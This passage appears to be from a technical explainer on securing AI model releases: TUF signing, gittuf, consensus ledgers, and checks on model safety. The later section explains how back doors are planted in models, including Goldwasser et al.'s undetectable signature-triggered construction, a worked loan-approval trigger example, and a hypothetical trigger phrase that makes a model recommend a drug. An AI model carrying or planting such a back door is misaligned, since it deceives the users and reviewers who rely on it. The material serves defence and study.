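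| Timestamp | The version and usually the hash of the current snapshot file | On a server that signs automatically |

The user's software must start with a genuine root file, which usually comes with the software. It then looks for newer root files and downloads the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. At each step it checks the signatures, version number and expiry date. Finally, it downloads the model files and compares their hashes with those in the targets file.

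In a rollback attack, an intruder serves an older release than the user has already seen. Suppose the March release was in version 6 of the targets file, and the maintainers replaced it with the June release in version 7. If a hospital's software has recorded version 7, it will refuse version 6. A new user's software has no recorded version, but it will reject the March timestamp file because that file has expired, and the intruder can't sign a new one without the timestamp key. Researchers can still download an old release if the maintainers keep it in the current targets file.

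In a freeze attack, the intruder withholds new releases instead. The maintainers fix a fault in September, but the hospital keeps receiving the June files, which are no older than the ones it already has. If the server signs a new timestamp file every day and each is valid for two days, then within two days the hospital's software will find only an expired file and report an error. The error alerts the hospital to a problem but doesn't get it the September release, because an attacker who controls the connection can always block a download.

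The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to stay on a connected server. A thief can use it to present an old snapshot file as current, but only until that file expires, and can't use it to add a malicious model to the targets file. The Update Framework's *Security* page gives the general principle that keys at high risk should carry little trust.

Expiry dates create work because somebody must keep signing even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls them "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and describes the threat they address as fairly narrow. If the five maintainers forget to renew their files, users' software will reject a good model. Expiry dates are therefore a poor fit for a research model that will never get another version, but a better one for a hospital that depends on prompt fixes.

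### Replacing a stolen key

Suppose a thief copies the fourth maintainer's root key. The maintainers write a new root file, version 2, that lists a replacement key. TUF requires version 2 to have signatures from a threshold of the keys in version 1 and a threshold of the keys in version 2. The first three maintainers' keys appear in both versions, so their signatures are enough. Software that has accepted version 2 ignores the stolen key.

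A user who has been offline for two years may still have version 1 when version 4 is current. The software downloads versions 2, 3 and 4 in turn and checks each against the one before it, so the user doesn't have to obtain the new keys by hand. An intruder at the hub can withhold version 2, but only until version 1 expires.

If a thief gets three root keys, they can write a root file that excludes the maintainers. The Update Framework's specification then advises sending users new root keys by a separate route, but warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible because the thief may already have installed malware. The maintainers also need a separate route if they lose three root keys, since nobody can then sign a valid new root file. They should use different keys for everyday releases and take the root keys out of storage only to change the root file.

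A hub could in principle apply TUF to all its repositories. The hub's targets role would delegate everything under example-lab/ to the five maintainers' keys and require signatures from three of them. An intruder on the hub's servers then couldn't publish an altered example-7b without also obtaining the hub's offline targets keys and using them to name different maintainers.

### gittuf's rules for each change

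TUF protects finished releases, while gittuf applies similar rules to every change in a Git repository. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues presented gittuf in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. Hosting services such as GitHub can already require several approvals, but one administrator can switch the rule off, make a change and switch it on again. Other users cannot check whether the service enforced the rule.

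gittuf stores the rules in the repository and requires a minimum number of the repository's owners to sign them. For example-7b, one rule could require three of the five maintainers to approve any change to the "main" branch. Another could let only two named maintainers edit the tokenizer. Either one could extend that permission to a colleague, but couldn't give anyone access to other files. A new set of rules is valid only if it meets the requirements of the old set, so a thief with one owner's key can't lower the number of signatures required.

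A change to the chat template would go through these steps.

1. A maintainer prepares the change and shows it to the others.
2. Two colleagues sign an approval. It names the branch, the commit it points to now, and the hash of the folder's contents after the change.
3. The first maintainer sends the new commit to the hosting service (Git users call this a push) and adds a signed entry to a log in the repository. The entry names the branch and its new commit, and contains the hash of the previous entry.
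4. Another user's gittuf program downloads the commit, the approvals and the log, and checks that the log has only grown.
5. The program finds the rules that applied when the maintainer pushed the change. It counts the signature on the log entry and the two approvals, which makes three.

The approval names the current commit so that nobody can reuse an old approval to move the branch back to an earlier state. Someone who controls the server can also point "main" at a different commit, and commit signatures won't reveal this because every commit is genuine. gittuf's log reveals it because the branch no longer matches the latest log entry.

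If a program finds a change that breaks the rules, any user who is allowed to push can correct it. gittuf adds a log entry that revokes the bad change and all later changes to the same branch, even those that had enough approvals, since they build on the bad one. It then adds a new commit that restores the last good contents. Moving the branch back instead could leave some users with the bad commit, because Git would treat their local branch as ahead of the server's.

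Owners replace a stolen key by changing the rules. Signatures made with the key before the rule change remain valid, so the project's history still passes verification. But if the thief used the key to sign changes before then, the maintainers have to find and revoke each one.

A dishonest hosting service could hide one maintainer's push from everyone else. The others would then add log entries that don't follow hers, and her program would detect this the next time it downloaded the log. The service would need the other maintainers' keys to keep adding entries to both versions of the log.

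Yelgundhalli and colleagues also examined seven real attacks on source code and concluded that gittuf would protect against similar ones. They reasoned from gittuf's design and didn't re-enact the attacks. In one attack, someone took over a Gentoo Linux administrator's GitHub account, removed every developer's access and pushed malicious changes. Anyone running gittuf's checks would have rejected those changes, but gittuf couldn't have restored the developers' access.

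### Measurements and adoption

The researchers measured gittuf on the public repositories of Git itself and of Kubernetes. They added the rules themselves and created log entries for past changes. The results therefore show gittuf's computational overhead, but not how real teams coped with the extra steps. For Kubernetes, the rules covered nearly 12,000 files and included more than 2,400 contributors' keys.

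gittuf increased the storage needed by between 0.7% and 3.62%. The largest increase was for the compressed Git repository, which grew from 273 to 283 MiB. The time to check new pushes depended mostly on whether there were rules for individual files.

| Pushes to check | Git, branch and tag rules | Kubernetes, branch rule only | Kubernetes, branch and file rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 2.9 s |
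| 100 | 0.7 s | 2.7 s | 47.1 s |
| 1,000 | 1.5 s | 22.1 s | 412.7 s |

With file rules, checking each push took 0.29 to 0.59 seconds on average. Someone who updates every day will barely notice the delay, but someone who has to check 1,000 Kubernetes pushes at once will wait almost seven minutes.

In early 2025, several open-source projects were using gittuf, including gittuf itself, and Bloomberg was testing it internally. By June it had reached beta, and OpenSSF had promoted it from a "sandbox" to an "incubating" project, according to OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025). Development has continued since then, and the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security* (2026) lists gittuf among the projects that eight trainees would help that summer.

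gittuf achieves all its goals only if every contributor uses it, because a push from anyone else leaves no log entry. Many developers don't even sign their commits. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33% of about 869,000 commits. Five maintainers can agree to change their habits, but a project with many occasional contributors will find this harder.

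The software also had gaps in May 2025, according to gittuf's design document. It didn't automatically check new log entries when it downloaded them, so users had to run the check themselves. It also accepts any change to a branch or tag that no rule covers, whereas TUF rejects any file not listed in its targets file. If the five maintainers protected "main" but forgot their release tags, a thief with one maintainer's hub token could attach a new tag, "v1.1", to altered weights without breaking a rule.

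### Large files outside Git

Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested gittuf only on program code, so its usefulness for model repositories can only be inferred. The main technical difference is that in a model repository, Git stores only a pointer file with the hash of each weight file, as Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* explains. gittuf can protect a pointer like any other small file, and maintainers who approve a pointer are approving one exact set of weights. Model size should therefore have almost no effect on gittuf's storage or checking time.

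But gittuf checks the pointer and not the weights. *Unveiling Security Vulnerabilities in Git Large File Storage Protocol* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the system that many hosting services use for large files. It describes an attack in which someone replaces a stored file on a server that doesn't properly verify uploads. The pointer stays the same, so every gittuf check would still succeed. The paper reports 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities of various kinds on 14 platforms. Hugging Face has since adopted a different storage system, Xet, so these results don't show whether its current storage has such a flaw.

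A user could close this gap by copying the Git repository without its large files and running gittuf on it. The user would then download the weights, hash them and compare the results with the approved pointers. Hashing 14 GB takes far longer than checking a push. A program that downloads only the model files never receives gittuf's log, so it can't run the gittuf check.

Freeze attacks are probably a bigger problem for models than for code. Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave them out of gittuf's scope because developers constantly e-mail and message each other, and would soon notice if one of them was seeing old data. A hospital that downloads example-7b has no such contact with the maintainers. gittuf has no equivalent of TUF's timestamp role and ignores expiry dates, so a dishonest hub could show the hospital the June log indefinitely. The maintainers could use gittuf to approve changes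 among themselves and TUF to deliver releases, but they would then have to maintain two systems.

### Approving weights that nobody can read

Reviewers of a code change can see which lines differ. If someone replaces the first weight file of example-7b, reviewers see one hash replaced by another in the pointer file, and the file size may not change. They can still read changes to the configuration, the chat template and any program code as usual.

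For weights, a 3-of-5 rule protects better against stolen keys than against a dishonest maintainer. A thief with one key can't supply the other two signatures, but a maintainer who has planted a back door can ask two honest colleagues to approve the file, and they would see nothing suspicious in the pointer.

Each reviewer can at least confirm that the file came from the agreed training run by getting its hash directly from the training server instead of from the colleague proposing the change. This catches a file swapped after training, but only tests of the model's behaviour could expose one that was already harmful. Yelgundhalli and colleagues suggest that gittuf could later require signed evidence that a change passed certain tests before it reaches a protected branch. For weights, such evidence would be more useful than another approval from someone who has seen only the hash.

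## Keeping the registry on a ledger run by consensus

After three maintainers of example-lab/example-7b sign the June release, somebody has to record it where users will look. If a single hub or transparency log operator keeps that record, the maintainers depend on that organisation to accept their entry and put it ahead of any conflicting one. Witnesses can expose a log operator who shows different histories to different users, but they can't make the operator add the June release.

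With a consensus ledger, several organisations keep the record together and vote on each new entry. No single operator can decide which release comes first, or show the hospital a different history from the one the maintainers see. A blockchain is a consensus ledger that groups entries into blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block.

### How many operators may lie

Suppose ten organisations run the registry and up to three of them may be Byzantine. The voting rule has to work whether those three stay silent or send some operators a vote for the genuine release and others a vote for an altered one.

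Three of the ten operators may never answer, so the registry can't wait for more than seven votes. Seven votes are also enough to stop two conflicting entries from both succeeding, for the same reason as with the ten witnesses. Any two groups of seven operators share at least four members, and at least one of those four is honest and won't vote for both entries.

With ten operators, up to three of whom may be dishonest or silent, the registry must require exactly seven votes for each entry. If six votes were enough, two groups of six might share only two operators, and both could be dishonest. If an entry needed eight votes, three silent operators could halt the registry.

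*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives the general condition that n operators can tolerate f dishonest ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1. The registry can wait for only n − f votes. Any two groups of that size share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members, and this number must be larger than f to guarantee that they share an honest one, so n must be greater than 3f. With nine operators, three of them dishonest, the registry could wait for only six votes, and two groups of six might share only the three dishonest operators.

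The guarantee no longer holds if four of the ten operators are dishonest. They can tell three honest operators about the genuine release and the other three about an altered one, then vote for both. Each version gets seven votes, which again gives the hospital and the maintainers a split view. The four can also refuse to vote, which leaves the six honest operators with too few votes to add anything.

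The arithmetic also depends on operators failing independently. Castro and Liskov advise using different software and a different operating system, administrator and administrator password for each computer. Ten organisations that install the same registry program could lose all ten computers to one flaw, but writing the program several times is expensive for a small registry.

### One release, from folder to download

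Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, puts requests into one agreed order. Wu, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* that many later protocols for ledgers with known members build on PBFT. A registry that used PBFT would process the June release as follows.

1. The maintainers hash all five files and combine the hashes into the root, 54.
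2. They upload the files to the hub, and preferably to a second storage service as well.
3. They submit an entry with the repository's name, the version, the root, the files' locations and three signatures.
4. One operator, the current leader, gives the entry the next free number, say 812, and sends this proposal to the other nine.
5. Each of the nine checks the signatures, makes sure that it hasn't accepted a different entry as number 812 from this leader, and tells all the others that it agrees.
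6. When an operator has matching messages from seven operators, counting the leader's proposal, it announces that it is ready to commit.
7. When it has seven such announcements, it records entry 812 after all the earlier entries.
8. The maintainers' program waits until four operators report the same result, because at most three can be lying.
9. The hospital's software looks up the repository, again requiring four identical answers. It downloads the files, hashes them and compares the root with 54.

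The second round of announcements protects the entry if the leader fails. Suppose the leader's computer breaks down just after one operator records the June release. When the others stop hearing from the leader, the next operator in a fixed order takes over. The new leader must first collect reports from seven operators about what they had agreed. At least one honest operator is both in this group and among the seven who announced that they were ready, so the June release appears in the reports and the new leader must propose it again as number 812. The other operators check the reports, so a dishonest new leader can't leave it out.

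A leader can't quietly ignore the maintainers either. If the maintainers get no reply, their program sends the entry to all ten operators, who replace the leader if it still doesn't propose the entry.

Consensus does not guarantee that the registry can add new entries when the network is unreliable. As Wu and colleagues explain, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no procedure without random choices can guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash, since the others can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one. PBFT keeps honest operators from recording conflicting entries however slow the network is, but it can add new entries only if messages arrive within a reasonable time.

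### Known organisations or open membership

The operators of a permissioned ledger are known organisations that admit one another, such as universities and companies. An open blockchain such as Ethereum lets anyone take part under an invented name. If each name had one vote there, one person could register enough names to outvote everybody else, which is called a Sybil attack. According to *Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence* (Witt, Fortes et al., 2024), open blockchains defend against this with computational or financial barriers. Bitcoin requires participants to use computing power, and Ethereum requires them to deposit money. An attacker therefore needs a large share of the computing power or deposited money, no matter how many names they register.

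| | Permissioned ledger with ten operators | Open blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who can operate it | Organisations that the members admit | Anyone who meets the cost |
| Protection against one party posing as many | Members check who each applicant is | Influence costs computing power or a deposit |
| Delay | Perhaps half a second between continents | On Ethereum, a new block every 12 seconds |
| Fees | None necessary, since members pay for their own computers | A fee for every entry |

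The half-second estimate assumes that a message takes a tenth of a second to arrive and that an entry needs five steps, from the maintainers' request to the operators' reply. Castro and Liskov found that a file service built on PBFT was only 3% slower than an ordinary one in normal operation, but that result may not apply to a registry with operators around the world.

PBFT also becomes unwieldy as membership grows, because operators send their votes to all the others. Adding one entry takes 2n(n − 1) messages among n operators, or 180 for ten operators and 19,800 for a hundred.

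Delay should hardly matter to the five maintainers, who publish a few times a year and can wait for the next Ethereum block. Who operates the ledger matters more. If the hub chooses all ten operators, or runs all ten computers in its own data centre, the ledger protects users little better than the hub's own database. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), though several of them work for a company that builds decentralised AI systems, point out in *SoK* that even separate operators may guard their computers unequally well.

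An open blockchain is harder for any group to shut down or censor than the permissioned registry, where four operators could block the June release by not voting for it. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, according to Allen and colleagues, although some other chains have failed repeatedly.

### An Ethereum registry from 2020

*Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets* (Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli, 2020) describes a registry designed for Ethereum that records where models and datasets come from. The registry uses a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that every node runs in the same way.

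The registry has three kinds of asset: datasets, models and operations (algorithms such as a training or anonymisation program). Each asset can have parents. A trained model's parents might be a dataset and a training algorithm, and the dataset's parent might be a collection program. Following these links backwards from a model shows its declared history.

To register an asset, the owner's software hashes the file, encrypts it and uploads it to outside storage. An asset with several files can go into one ZIP archive, so a single hash could cover both the weights and the chat template. The software then calls the contract's addAsset function with the hash, the download address, a description and the list of parents. The contract writes these details to Ethereum's event logs, which are cheaper than its ordinary storage, and makes the calling account the asset's maintainer.

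Anyone who wants the file sends the contract a request with their public key. If the maintainer agrees, the maintainer's software encrypts the file's key with that public key and publishes the result, which only the requester can decrypt. The public can therefore see who received access, but nothing stops a recipient from passing the file's key on.

The researchers modelled a project at the Technical University of Munich that trained AI to recognise the stages of surgery. Registering and exchanging the project's data, algorithms and models took ten steps. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Registering the raw data used 77,868 units and cost 16.4 US cents, and the ten steps together cost $2.21.

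Those costs don't match the gas price stated in the paper, 10⁻⁹ ether per unit. They fit a price ten times that, with ether at $210. At the stated price, the total would have been about 22 cents. The figures also date from 2020. The fee is the gas used times the price of gas times the price of ether, so if both prices rose tenfold, the 16-cent registration would cost about $16.

Lüthi and colleagues tested the contract only on a local network, so they measured gas but not how long a registration would wait for a block. They also found that registering an asset with more than about 1,200 parents would have exceeded Ethereum's gas limit at the time.

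A registry for example-7b would have to fill gaps in the design's defence against tampering. The paper describes no check that the account registering a model belongs to the model's real publisher, so the maintainers would have to announce their account through another channel. Each asset also has only one maintainer account. A thief with that account's key could add a download address or transfer the asset to somebody else. Under a contract with a 3-of-5 rule, the thief would need two more keys.

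### Weights outside the ledger

Every full participant in a ledger keeps a copy of everything on it. One release of example-7b is 14 GB, so ten operators would need 140 GB between them to store it, and an open blockchain with thousands of nodes would hold thousands of copies. Ethereum's average block is kilobytes, according to Witt and colleagues. At 100 kilobytes per block, the release would fill 140,000 blocks and take more than 19 days to publish, even if nobody else used the network.

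A ledger can store a small model in full. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) describes a registry on a layer-2 network, a cheaper system that runs on top of Ethereum. The model's parameters move from there to the main chain when a contract needs to run the model. For a model as large as example-7b, the ledger can hold only a hash, which is 32 bytes with SHA-256.

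The files often go to IPFS, a network in which computers store and request data by its hash. *Decentralized Weather Forecasting via Distributed Machine Learning and Blockchain-Based Model Validation* (2025) uses IPFS in a prototype. Its contract, like the one from 2020, ran on a local test chain. Because an IPFS address is derived from the data, nobody can swap the weights behind an existing address, but somebody still has to keep a copy online.

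Ledger designs tend not to address how the model data itself stays available. *HadAgent* (2026), a system for running AI models across many computers, assumes that all of them can get the same weights from somewhere else. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025), designed for groups that train a model together, permanently records hashes of the model updates but automatically deletes the updates from old rounds to save disk space.

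If every copy of the June release disappears, entry 812 will still contain its root hash, but nobody can reconstruct 14 GB of weights from a hash. If a former user finds a copy on an old server, anyone can check it against the entry without trusting that user. The maintainers should therefore list several locations for the weights, and an archive with no stake in the model would be a sensible one.

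The operators could download the files and check them before voting. This would stop the maintainers from registering a root with no files behind it, but it would take ten downloads of 14 GB, and a storage service that responded to some operators and not others could delay the vote. *AuditFL* (2026), a ledger for groups that train models together, keeps downloads out of the voting for this reason. Its operators check only that an identifier has the right form and belongs to the right task. If a participant's contribution can't be found in time, the training round goes ahead without it.

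### Entries that nobody can erase

Suppose a thief gets three maintainers' keys and registers an altered release as entry 813. The signatures are valid, so the honest operators vote for it. The maintainers can't delete the entry. They can only replace the stolen keys and add a new entry, say entry 820, that withdraws the release. This protects users whose software checks for withdrawals before it accepts a release, but not a hospital that relies on a copy of the ledger saved before entry 820.

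To get a current answer, the hospital's software can submit its lookup as a numbered request, which the operators answer only after processing every earlier entry, including the withdrawal. Millions of downloads would then require millions of extra votes. It would take less work for the operators to sign a summary of the current releases every hour and for users to reject old summaries, much as they reject expired timestamp files in TUF.

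Personal information is harder to handle. Lüthi and colleagues warn that anyone can read the descriptions in their registry, and a maintainer who types a patient's name into one can't remove it. They suggest that when someone asks for their data to be erased, the maintainer could notify everyone who received the dataset. This may get the copies deleted, but it leaves the description on the blockchain. Ten permissioned operators could agree to erase an entry from all their copies, but an attacker able to pressure all ten could demand the same.

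If someone submits a false claim, the blockchain also preserves that error permanently, according to Allen and colleagues. A recorded hash doesn't show which model a company is running, either. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system that registers its model's hash on a ledger and attaches the hash to each signed answer, but acknowledges that an intruder who controlled the server could run a different model.

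### Ledger or witnessed log

A ledger is most useful when the registry must settle disputes as well as record them. For example, attackers have been able to register abandoned names on Hugging Face. A ledger's operators could apply a rule that nobody may claim a name that has belonged to someone else, and an attacker's claim would fail unless enough of them broke the rule. The operator of a log could promise the same, but if that operator gave in to pressure or was hacked, witnesses would still sign the log and the name would have a new owner until somebody objected. Rival companies, or institutions in rival countries, may also be unable to agree on anyone to run a log.

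The order of entries can also be worth money. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024) describes a competition on Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency, in which participants train language models for rewards. They upload each model to Hugging Face and record the repository and the model's hash on the blockchain. Since everyone can download the leading model, a cheat could change it slightly and submit it as new. The scoring therefore requires a later model to beat earlier ones by a fixed margin. Whoever controlled the order of entries could redirect the rewards, which is a good reason not to give one company that control.

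The maintainers of example-7b have no such prize to protect and mainly need everyone to see the same list of releases. A log with ten witnesses can provide that if users require seven cosignatures. The witnesses only check a short proof and sign, so they don't need to vote in rounds, replace leaders or apply the registry's rules. If the log's operator refuses the June release, the maintainers will notice at once and can use another log, as long as users' software accepts it. Both a log and a consensus ledger will accept a release signed with stolen keys.

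The operator of a public log could also post the log's latest root on an open blockchain every hour, so that users could compare it with the root they received. At 16 cents per entry, this would cost about $1,400 a year, however many releases the log contained. The operator would still choose which releases to accept.

For an ordinary model repository, a witnessed log seems the better choice, because the ledger's main extra benefit is protection against an operator who refuses entries, and such refusals are easy to notice. This judgement is based on how the systems work, not on measurements of both doing the same job. Allen and colleagues consider publishing a model's hash on a blockchain a useful application of the technology, and liken it to the append-only logs that browsers' certificate system already uses. They also call for more rigorous comparisons of the costs of decentralised and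 centralised AI systems.

None of the large hubs, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, is known to keep its registry on a consensus ledger. Allen and colleagues report more broadly that decentralised governance and infrastructure management have yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI. The Bittensor competition comes closest, but Hugging Face's only role is to store the files. Its usual download tools don't check the blockchain, so the recorded hash protects only people who know about it and check it themselves.

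## Judging whether a correctly signed contribution is safe

A harmful model will pass signature, log and ledger checks if its real publisher signs it. Suppose one maintainer of example-lab/example-7b trains the next version to recommend a particular drug whenever a question contains a certain rare phrase. Two colleagues try the model, find nothing wrong and sign it too, so a hospital's software accepts the signatures and installs it. An outside company hired to train the model could add the same behavior without the maintainers' knowledge.

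Researchers call a hidden rule of this kind a back door, and an input that sets it off a trigger. Reviewers can test a model for back doors before accepting it, but every test is limited in what it can find.

### Back doors that tests cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The classifier performs well when the bank tests it on applications kept back from training. But the company has built in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants.

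One way to build such a back door is to put a signature check inside the classifier. The classifier hashes everything in an application except the last three digits of the amount, and treats those digits as a possible signature. With the toy signature scheme from the earlier example, the company uses its private key, 77, to compute the signature 80 for an application with the hash 54. It tells the applicant to ask for $25,080 instead of $25,000. The classifier raises 80 to the power 5, divides by 119 and gets the remainder 54, which matches the hash, so it approves the loan. If the signature doesn't match, the ordinary classifier decides.

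A tester could find the right ending here by trying all 119 possibilities. With a real signature scheme, nobody knows a practical way to find the right ending without the private key.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this method works on any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and digital signatures already depend on them. Someone who can only send inputs to the altered model can't tell it from the original. Reading the weights may reveal the signature check, but it still doesn't let them find an input on which the two models differ.

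Another construction hides the back door even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only by making those random weights follow a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the classifier's decision. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

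These proofs limit any acceptance test a hub could run in a practical amount of time. Such a test must accept the backdoored models about as often as honestly trained ones, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. Keeping the test secret or running it for longer within that limit doesn't change this.

The second proof doesn't cover language models, so it is still unknown whether somebody could hide a back door in example-7b from every practical inspection of its weights. But reviewers usually test only a model's answers, and those tests are unlikely to reveal a hidden back door.

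Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a back door without finding it. Further training can fail, because they show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. The bank could add random noise to each application and average the results, which defeats triggers that rely on small changes. But it would have to know how large the changes can be, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. The company could also prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, as long as the bank supplied the random numbers or could check where they came from, but this doesn't help a bank that relies on the company to choose the algorithm.

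An attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a back door only through the labels of training examples. If the model can learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, so can a defender's model. A defender who can read the weights and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule that determines which inputs are triggers.

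Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used 10,000 triggers. When the secret rule depended on one number in the list, the attacked models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, both sets of models did no better than guessing.

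For example-7b, this means that an outsider who supplies mislabelled data has less power than a maintainer who can edit the weights directly. However, the defender needs examples of triggers, and reviewers rarely have any before a release. In one experiment, the defender found them by searching the backdoored model. This worked for triggers made of up to eight strings and mostly failed at ten, but the defender already knew which malicious reply to look for.

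### What scanners find in a file

Scanning is easier because scanners look only for malicious code. Pickle files, which can contain malicious code, are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them.

Most scanners read a file without running it and compare the functions it calls with lists of safe or dangerous ones. This causes false alarms because the same function can rebuild a harmless model or start an attack. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 files that the researchers classed as harmless. Those 706 included all 21 files in the sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe".

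Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested models for malicious behaviour by running them. Their program, ModelShield, loads a model, gives it made-up input and records the system calls it makes, such as those that open a network connection. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, where they made up about one in 2,600 of those scanned. One contained a reverse shell that had gone undetected for three days, and users had downloaded that model 108 times.

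The table compares how many of those 41 models other scanners caught with their false alarms in Qin and colleagues' tests.

| Scanner | Malicious models caught | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 4% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 25% |
| Fickling | 80% | Over 99% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | Not tested |

Fickling flagged nearly everything, so its 80% is less impressive than it looks. ModelScan raised few false alarms but could read only about 70% of the files. The first column is also biased in ModelShield's favor, because the 41 malicious models don't include any that it missed. ModelShield can miss code that doesn't run during the test, such as code that waits for a certain date.

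Avoiding pickle removes much, but not all, of this danger. Digregorio and colleagues point out that TensorFlow's SavedModel format also allows arbitrary code to run, even though it stores a network as a graph of operations instead of Python code.

Neither kind of scanner would flag the version of example-7b that recommends a drug. Even when the model runs, it makes the same requests to the operating system whichever drug it names.

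### Deposits that contributors can lose

Some designs let a group decide whether a contribution is safe. Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, describe a small model on Ethereum to which anyone can add training examples. Under one of their schemes, contributors pay a deposit, which they lose if an example later appears to be wrong.

1. The creator publishes a model that already classifies most inputs correctly.
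2. A contributor submits a labelled example, such as a film review marked "positive", and pays a deposit. The deposit is higher if somebody has updated the model recently, which makes a burst of submissions expensive.
3. The contract stores the example and trains the model on it.
4. Anyone who disagrees can submit the same review with a different label and a deposit of their own. Harris and Waggoner suggest allowing at least a week for this.
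5. The contributor then asks for a refund. If the model now predicts the contributor's label, the contract returns the full deposit and records the example as good.
6. If the model predicts a different label, other contributors can take shares of the deposit. Only people who have already had a refund qualify, and their shares depend on how many they have had.

If a deposit is $10 and all contributors together have earned refunds on 20 examples, someone who submitted six of those examples can take $3 of the deposit. A cheat can't simply recover a lost deposit through a second account, because that account must first earn refunds with good examples.

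Harris and Waggoner simulated the scheme with film reviews and a simple model that checks for 1,000 common words. They used one honest and one malicious contributor to represent many. The malicious contributor was willing to spend about twice as much on deposits as the honest one and submitted data about one sixth as often. The model kept its accuracy, and the honest contributor made a profit.

The scheme's weakness is that refunds depend on the model under attack. Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that a wealthy attacker could corrupt the model, and users would then have to return to an earlier version. An honest contributor may also lose a deposit by submitting something correct that the model hasn't yet learned.

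A back door might cost the attacker almost nothing. Suppose the attacker submits reviews that contain a nonsense word and labels them all "positive". Unless somebody notices and corrects them, the model learns to associate the word with that label and still predicts it at refund time, so the attacker gets every deposit back. The simulation measured overall accuracy, which such a back door would hardly change.

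The scheme is also limited to small models. In May 2019, putting a model with 100 weights on Ethereum cost about $4, and adding an example cost 19 to 26 cents. Example-7b has 70 million times as many parameters as that model.

### Scores on hidden test data

Harris and Waggoner's other paid scheme assesses contributions using a test set that contributors can't see in full, instead of the model's own predictions. A sponsor puts up a reward, divides the test data into 100 parts and publishes a hash of each. The contract picks ten parts at random, and the sponsor reveals them. Each contributor then stakes one unit of currency and updates the model. At the end, the sponsor reveals the other 90 parts, and the contract checks them against the hashes, so the sponsor can't change the test after seeing the contributions.

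Each contributor earns the amount by which they reduced the model's error. With a reward of one unit, someone who lowers the error from 0.40 to 0.30 gains 0.10. If the next person raises it to 0.35, they lose 0.05 of their stake. False identities don't help, because someone who makes the first improvement in two steps under two names still earns 0.10 in total.

A dishonest sponsor could fill the test set with wrong labels and have a friend submit matching data, at the expense of honest contributors. If the whole test set were wrong, the ten revealed parts would show it. But if the sponsor corrupts only five of the 100 parts, there is a 58% chance that none of them is among the ten.

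A hub could instead appoint ten validators, each with their own hidden test, and accept a model if seven report a good score. Seven colluding validators could then approve anything, and even one could leak a test to a friend, who would train a model on the answers. If anyone may become a validator, an attacker could also gain extra votes by registering under false names (a Sybil attack), even though false names are useless for collecting rewards.

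Honest validators can fail too. If the trigger phrase in example-7b occurs in one question in ten million, and each of the ten validators asks 1,000 questions, the chance that any of them encounters it is about 0.1%, so they would almost certainly approve the model unanimously.

### Repeating the computation

Validators can check whether a result came from the stated computation without judging its quality. Several of them repeat the computation and compare their results. For ordinary programs they can compare hashes, but with AI models the hashes of correct results may not match, because computers can round numbers differently.

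For example, a computer that keeps four digits calculates 1000 + 0.4 as 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. Two honest validators may therefore get slightly different results with unrelated hashes, and seem to disagree completely.

Kim, Isozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reproducibility and Consensus*, use hashes that change only slightly when an image changes slightly. The simplest hash shrinks the image to a small grey grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average. Validators accept two images as the same if their hashes differ in at most two places.

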